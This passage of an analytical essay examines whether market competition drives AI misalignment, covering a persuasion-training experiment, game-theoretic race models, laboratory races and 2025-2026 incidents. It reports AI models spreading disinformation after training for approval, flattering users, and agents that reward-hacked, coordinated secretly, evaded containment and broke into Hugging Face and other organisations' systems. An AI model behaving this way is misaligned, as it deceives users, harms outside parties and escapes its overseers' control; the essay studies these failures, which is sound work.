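| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was social media disinformation from the Llama model, which became less common.

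Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Misrepresentation by the Qwen model rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, from about nine sales pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. The abstract also combines results from different tests. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in deception from text feedback, but deception rose by 5.7% for the model and method that produced the 6.3% gain. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

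El and Zou's results also depend on their definitions. They counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, which caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 but would also catch a harmless figure. They tested for populism by looking for phrases such as "take back", which may make a speech more partisan without making it false.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models still won more votes. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

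In a further test, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, so the training made pitches more persuasive to real people, at least in sales. It is unclear whether people would keep choosing misleading pitches after receiving the product. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, criticises the use of a few AI characters to represent large human audiences. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. No independent team appears to have replicated the experiment.

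### Rivalry or the objective?

Although El and Zou describe their experiment as competition, both messages in each training pair came from the same model. There was no second seller with its own strategy, and nobody changed a pitch in response to a rival's success. A monopolist could use the same method to find out which of its own advertisements sold best.

A better test would train the same model under several conditions. One group of models would learn from messages chosen at random, to show how much extra training alone changes their behaviour. This control is needed because the Qwen model's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its share of the sales vote rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it is hard to attribute the change to success with customers. In a second group, each model would be a monopolist. Each customer would see one pitch and decide whether to buy, and training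 would reward sales. In a third group, separately trained sellers would compete for the same customers and adjust to each other over many rounds.

If the monopolist became as deceptive as the competing sellers, the sales objective would explain the deception. If the competing sellers became more deceptive than the monopolist, and increasingly so as they responded to each other, competition would have an effect of its own. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with training that rewards repeat purchases by customers who have seen what they bought. A fall in deception would suggest that the original problem was measuring success by immediate approval.

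Li and colleagues compared the profits of the same models with and without rivals. Twelve models earned an average of $1,447 in the competitive simulation and $3,076 when they ran a business alone. The researchers could not do the same for misaligned emails between agents, because a single agent has no rivals to write to. They could instead count the false statements that agents make to suppliers in both settings.

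Theoretical work also gives reasons to doubt that more rivals always make things worse. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sketches an extension of its model to several AI providers and suggests that its results should not depend qualitatively on the number of providers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives an example in which rivalry helps: several drug companies each offer doctors an AI model that favours the company's own drug. If all the relevant companies take part, the models' biases cancel out, and a doctor who consults all of them can do as well as with an unbiased model. The follow-up paper *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different interests.

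Sycophancy probably doesn't fit this result. In its simplest form, the theory requires that some weighted sum of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, match the user's interests. Suppose provider *i* values the user's benefit *u* plus an amount *b<sub>i</sub>* of extra engagement *e*, and every *b<sub>i</sub>* is greater than zero. With weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, the sum is

(Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*)*u* + (Σ*w<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>*)*e*.

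The engagement term disappears only if all the weights are zero. Each drug company wants doctors to choose its own drug, but all chatbot companies gain when people spend more time with their products, so adding more chatbot companies does not cancel the bias. A provider that cared very little about engagement would bring the market close to the required condition, if it could stay in business.

Rivalry could still be one reason a company chooses immediate approval as its training objective. If people try several chatbots and quickly settle on the most pleasant, a company that trains for their long-term benefit may lose them before the benefit becomes apparent. A monopolist could wait, though it might choose not to. Researchers would need companies' internal records to check whether developers adopted approval signals after losing users to a rival.

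When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks. In this one small case, OpenAI was willing to turn away some business despite having competitors, but its restrictions did not cover the kinds of persuasion businesses are most likely to buy.

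## What do models and experiments on races show about speed and safety?

The language models in *Moloch's Bargain* competed for votes, but no rival seller responded to them. Game theorists study rivalry more directly by modeling developers who can trade safety for speed and calculating how much safety each would give up to get ahead. Other researchers have had people and language models play such races. Nearly all of this work bears on the release claim, because the developers in it choose how much care to take before they finish a system. Nobody in these races trains an AI, so this work provides little evidence about whether competition creates flaws.

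### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *m*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

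A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. To find one, suppose every team chooses the same safety level *s*, and one team considers cutting its level by a tiny amount ε.

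- **Gain:** The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/*m*, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's and the AI works with probability *s*. The expected gain is ε*se*/*m*.
- **Cost:** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

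The team has no reason to change when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = *m*/(*ne*),

with a cap at 1. If *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If two teams lower their enmity to 0.5, they choose *s* = 1 and the risk disappears. A larger *m* also makes teams safer, because when they differ widely in skill, a small cut in precautions seldom changes who wins.

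Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. The risk is also 67% if all the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader then cuts corners when a rival is close behind. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later research which found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except when rivalry is fierce and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

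### What if effort can't make a system safe?

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a winner who takes every precaution faces no risk. The dispute over root causes is largely about whether that assumption is true. A small change to the model, which is an illustration and does not appear in their paper, shows how much the results depend on it.

If the probability of disaster is 1 − *ks* instead of 1 − *s*, where *k* measures how safe full effort can make a system with the methods available, the gain from cutting safety becomes ε*kse*/*m* and the loss becomes ε*k*/*n*. The *k* cancels, so teams choose the same *s* as before, but their risk of disaster is different. The table uses *m* = 1 and *e* = 1.

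| How safe full effort can make a system | Two racing teams | One team with no rival |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.6 | 70% | 40% |
| *k* = 1 | 50% | 0% |

If *k* is 1, the race causes all of the risk. If *k* is 0.6, ending the race removes 30 percentage points and leaves 40. Better methods also reduce the risk less during a race, because the racing teams don't use them fully. Raising *k* from 0.6 to 1 lowers the risk by 40 points for the lone team but only 20 for the racing teams. As in Pinter's model of diverted computing capacity, how much each remedy helps depends on the other.

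Anyone who calls competition the root cause is in effect claiming that *k* is close to 1, or that it would be if developers had more time. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't test either claim, and neither can most later models. These models are built on the assumption that developers can achieve safety through effort, money or time, so the results can show how much competition increases the incentive to skimp on safety, but not whether developers who didn't skimp would succeed.

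### Why would a firm race at a loss?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to lead to a catastrophe if it arrives.

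They also find a critical market size. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI, but in larger ones they race even though the expected value of reaching it is negative. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

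The critical size also matters for policies that ration computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they may lower the risk of catastrophe in a market below that size and raise it in a market above it. They may help in the smaller market because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. In this model, if one firm convincingly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

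The finance researcher David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide when to deploy an AGI. A simplified comparison conveys the idea. Suppose your rival is about to deploy. Whichever of you goes first, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs each of you *D*. Otherwise the first to deploy gains *V* and the other gets nothing. Your expected payoffs are

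deploy first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

let the rival deploy: −*pD*

The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which is positive however large *D* is, because the catastrophe harms you equally either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players rationally deploy despite expecting a loss, which here means *pD* > (1 − *p*)*V*. A bigger catastrophe enlarges this region because it turns more deployments into expected losses without discouraging any.

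Tan proposes two ways to close the region. A government could make the player who deploys liable for 2*D*, the harm to both players, or the players could agree to share the prize. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, but he thinks liability would still deter developers because they couldn't know whether a failure would be small or total. He doesn't expect smaller disasters to slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

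*D* cancels out only if the rival would deploy regardless of what you do, and at the same risk. If your waiting would lead the rival to wait, or would give researchers time to make the system safer, *D* matters again.

### When would firms choose to pause?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms that respond to each other, choosing at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. Beyond it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

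If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If they keep level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but the danger disappears. Pacing together is therefore better for both when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ is a rate that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold onward. If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, pacing is better once the danger exceeds about 5% a year.

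Two firms don't always do what would be better for both. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so firms might race only because each expects the other to. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. This result doesn't require firms to care about the public, because the only harm they count is their own lost profit. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

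Enough danger stops the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. Tan's players make one irreversible decision, and the loser gets almost nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause, resume and catch up, and a firm that is behind still earns money. Their model better fits today's market, where several companies sell competing AI models. Tan is concerned with a future system that would give its owner lasting dominance, and nobody knows whether any system will.

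The two-firm model also reverses Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. If a firm can hide its newest system for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Openness helps in this model because the firms can respond to what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can only use the information to decide how much safety to give up.

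### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

AI races are often compared to a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The comparison is popular because it explains why everyone might keep building a technology they fear. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth.

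The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes the comparison with a model in which two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent system or pause. Winning with a system that stays under control is worth *W*, losing to the rival's system costs *W*, and a catastrophe costs *D*. The winner loses control with probability *q*. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and loss from winning and losing average to zero. These are the payoffs to one side:

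| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| **Build** | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If the rival builds, building is always better. If the rival pauses, building is better only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, both sides will pause if each trusts the other to, and both will build if they don't.

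The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as victory is good. The essay quotes a writer who said that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", which in this model amounts to the second assumption.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" and that the assumptions which seem to justify racing also make it extremely dangerous. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises a game-theoretic paper that found a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions. It adds that whether those conditions hold now is a separate question.

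Tan notes that, despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He objects that this argument for mutual restraint describes players who are still deciding whether to race. Once the race is under way, he argues, each player assumes the other will accelerate, and the best response is to build as well.

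That last step follows from the payoff table, but Tan's reply concerns what rivals expect of each other, not their payoffs. If each side could verify that the other had stopped, and *q* was above the threshold, neither would have a reason to restart. In a true prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need penalties as well as verification. The dispute therefore affects which kind of treaty to attempt.

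The objection's main weakness is that the threshold depends on the values and beliefs of the people who decide. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value victory far more than the model suggests. An essay in *Time* observed that researchers and investors who seek fame and fortune may care much more than the public about which company wins. A high *W* or a low estimate of *q* turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the rest of society would rather pause.

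### How much faster do rivals go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, the period lasts 18 months when the companies race, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

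Gan separates two causes of the gap in risk. The companies compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. If he removes competition for the prize first, over 90% of the gap disappears. If he removes the other cause first, competition for the prize accounts for less of the gap, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. When he assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, competition's share falls to 69% if he removes it first and to 44% on average.

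These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then adjusted the strength of competition until they chose to do so. Any speed that his other factors couldn't explain therefore counts as an effect of competition. If companies hurry because their leaders think the danger is small, much of that haste would still count as an effect of competition. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed behaviour.

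The benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption in Gan's model that a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger of every later stage by nearly two thirds. If the extra time taught researchers nothing, going slowly would mainly prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems. A supporter of the root claim could accept this assumption and find the model persuasive, but someone who doubts that researchers know how to make progress would reject it.

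Gan also finds that when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Complete openness would work better, because if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the coordinated pace. In practice, though, companies publish late and keep some research private. Gan expects the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 to have little effect on speed, because it requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

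### When help for safer developers backfires

Rivals' reactions can also undo well-meant subsidies. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance *p* and safety *s*. Performance determines a developer's chance of winning, and safety determines the chance of avoiding disaster:

*p* = *B* · *X<sub>p</sub>*<sup>β</sup>

*s* = *A* · *X<sub>s</sub>*<sup>α</sup> · *p*<sup>−θ</sup>

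Here *X<sub>p</sub>* and *X<sub>s</sub>* are the amounts of computing power used for each, *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as more of it is used. The term θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so a high θ means a high safety tax. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing power by a factor *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*<sup>α − θβ</sup>.

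Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical developers safer when θ is below α/β and less safe when θ is above it. Giving cheaper computing power to only one developer can lower safety at first, because it intensifies the race. A very large subsidy raises safety, because it puts that developer so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and the developer can then concentrate on safety.

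Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more cautious developer usually improves safety when that developer takes safety much more seriously than its competitors, but only if the danger comes from the winner's system alone. When the difference in caution is modest, the subsidy often reduces safety. In one version of the model, the less cautious rival responds by cutting corners, and the cautious developer can't fully make up for it.

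Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many sample values but did not prove them. In their model, as in the others, enough spending makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely.

### People in a laboratory race

Real people may behave differently from the rational developers in theoretical models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, the player earned 2 and 0.6.

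The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it averaged nine. The player in front won 100 points, or both split them if they tied. Each winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 in the 60% group, and 7 in the 90% group.

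Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that players would make fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also preregistered that a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

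The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step that player was ahead. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are exploratory associations and don't isolate causes.

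One would expect people to copy a rival's haste in a race to the bottom. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Even a lone player might have chosen Unsafe for the higher pay. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in the real cases that worry critics it would fall on outsiders too.

### Language models in the same race

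Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent check. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

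Models with averages close to the human one did not necessarily play like people. People's choices varied widely, while most models stuck to a narrow range of strategies. Pham and colleagues also gave some models descriptions of how much risk a company's leader liked to take. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised those models' rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

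The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how the state of the race would change only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models, so those models' Unsafe choices may partly reflect mistakes.

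Adding competitors did not steadily increase how often models chose Unsafe. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results don't refute the theoretical prediction that more rivals mean less safety, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

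In both experiments, players could be safe just by choosing the Safe option, and they knew exactly how much risk it avoided, whereas a developer has to find out how to build a safe AI system and how to tell whether it worked. Researchers could bring the game closer to the developer's situation by making Safe development fail some of the time, as in the example with *k* below 1, and by including players who have no rival.

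## What do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about commercial pressure?

In the laboratory races, researchers recorded every choice between speed and safety. AI companies make most such choices in private, but OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of several incidents in 2025 and 2026. For each incident, this section covers the technical flaw, the decision that allowed it to cause harm, the company's stated reasons for that decision, and other possible explanations for it.

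Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A company has legal and commercial reasons not to say that it skipped a check to beat a rival, so its silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part, and it doesn't show that competition did play a part.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update made several changes, including a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to the model's memory of its users, and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

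OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways before launch. Automated tests measured skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly covered harm that malicious users could do with the model's help. A small group of ordinary users also tried the update while OpenAI tracked their clicks, preferences and usage.

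The model did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, but some staff testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its employees had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the model. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The episode was short, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

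In that post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it said it had launched because the trial users responded well. It didn't mention a rival or a deadline in either.

OpenAI let clicks, preferences and usage, which show whether people like a product, outweigh its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. This points to a commercial aim, but showing that competition mattered would require evidence that OpenAI accepted the risk because another company was about to release something. The update seems to have been fairly routine, since OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

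Overconfidence is a simpler explanation, and Askell and colleagues noted it as a possible cause of harmful releases. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions.

The release claim also requires that a longer or better check would have caught the flaw. Another month of the same tests probably wouldn't have, because none of them measured sycophancy. But users noticed the problem within days, so a short trial in which volunteers reported what bothered them might have caught it too. OpenAI promised to add such a trial for some updates, to test for sycophancy, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Detecting the flaw required no scientific advance, which counts against a purely technical explanation of its release.

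### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

About 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July,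 obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI attributes much of this to reward hacking. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they became more likely to use forbidden methods the longer they worked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. But METR found that they already had a way to produce the right answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

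OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, while investigating an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of part of the company's internal research systems. They shut down the affected system, revoked the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act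 on several warnings.

OpenAI also did not monitor these tests with software it already had, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It applied this software to many training runs and to most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it expanded the monitoring after the incident, so the earlier version might have done worse.

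OpenAI's explanations are organisational. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the company's rules on when to escalate a warning were not clear enough. Its monitoring had historically focused on coding agents instead of research tests. OpenAI does not name haste or competition as a cause, and it was still reviewing how staff had responded to the warnings when it published its report.

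Some details do fit the economic explanation. OpenAI restarted the tests only two days after finding a serious intrusion, and it gives no reason for the speed. It also says that its later safety work, which included pausing some training, came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The safety tax was therefore real, and a company under competitive pressure has a motive to avoid it. But OpenAI has not published evidence that competitive pressure led anyone to do so.

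Commercial demand might also have shaped the agents' persistence. OpenAI calls models that work persistently for long periods "crucial for solving complex tasks" and says that the same persistence amplified the misconduct. It also says that some training runs rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. This partly supports the hypothesis that developers who want agents to finish long jobs may teach them to evade restrictions. However, OpenAI does not say that it trained for persistence because customers wanted it, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

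A simpler explanation is that staff mistook a new kind of problem for a familiar one. They closed a security hole, as they would after an ordinary intrusion, but the agents looked for another. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case in which a group of automated agents acted offensively without authorisation, so its responders had no precedent to follow. One team also had information that did not reach the people who needed it, which is a well-known cause of accidents in the system safety tradition that Dobbe applied to AI.

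The independent investigation can't show which of these explanations is right. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set the dates they were to cover, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. They therefore had no mandate to ask why managers kept the tests running. They also relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the enormous record, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

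NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that outside researchers criticised the inquiry as too limited. It also says a separate group of researchers found what was probably another swarm of OpenAI agents on the open internet from May onward. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about the swarm and had not disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment about this. More than 15 US states and Senator Josh Hawley have opened investigations into the company over the Hugging Face attack. These investigations might obtain the internal messages that would show whether competition affected the decisions.

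### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity and found no others of similar severity.

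All four incidents occurred in security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts in its products. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

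Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September after re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the model could reach it. Anthropic now identifies two flaws: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

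Anthropic says its original mistake came partly from wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The motive for this haste was openness rather than sales, so rushed judgements at AI companies don't always have a commercial cause.

Two decisions allowed the flaws to do harm. The first concerned containment, for which Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct set-up of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

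The other decision concerned training. Anthropic trains models partly in automated environments, which set a task and reward the model for completing it. Some of these environments contain loopholes that encourage reward hacking. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

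This is the clearest statement by either company that speed may have contributed to an alignment failure. Unlike the other evidence, it supports the generation claim as well as the release claim, because the hurried decisions affected what the models learned. But the link between haste and the incidents is uncertain. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly encourage it. The link to recklessness is more plausible, because Anthropic deliberately trained a test model on 80 faulty environments and found that the model would take harmful actions to complete tasks in simulations.

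The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened before the spring backlog. Anthropic says it trained that model on a substantially different mix of environments.

Even if the pace of production contributed, Anthropic does not say why it was so fast. Rivalry with OpenAI is one possible reason, but a company might also need more environments because its models had mastered the old ones, or make more because AI tools made them easier to write. In the same post, Anthropic warns about "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" across the industry and supports a coordinated slowdown, but it does not say that those dynamics caused its own incidents.

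The other main explanation is that existing tests couldn't reveal the problem. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but calls building tests that predict real-world behaviour an open research question. Even with more time, a company would still have had to think of testing for this situation.

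The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has no products to sell and no competitors. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its security tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Testers without commercial pressure can therefore also let a flawed model do things they did not authorise. The incident does not show where the flaw came from, since Anthropic had trained the model while competing with other developers.

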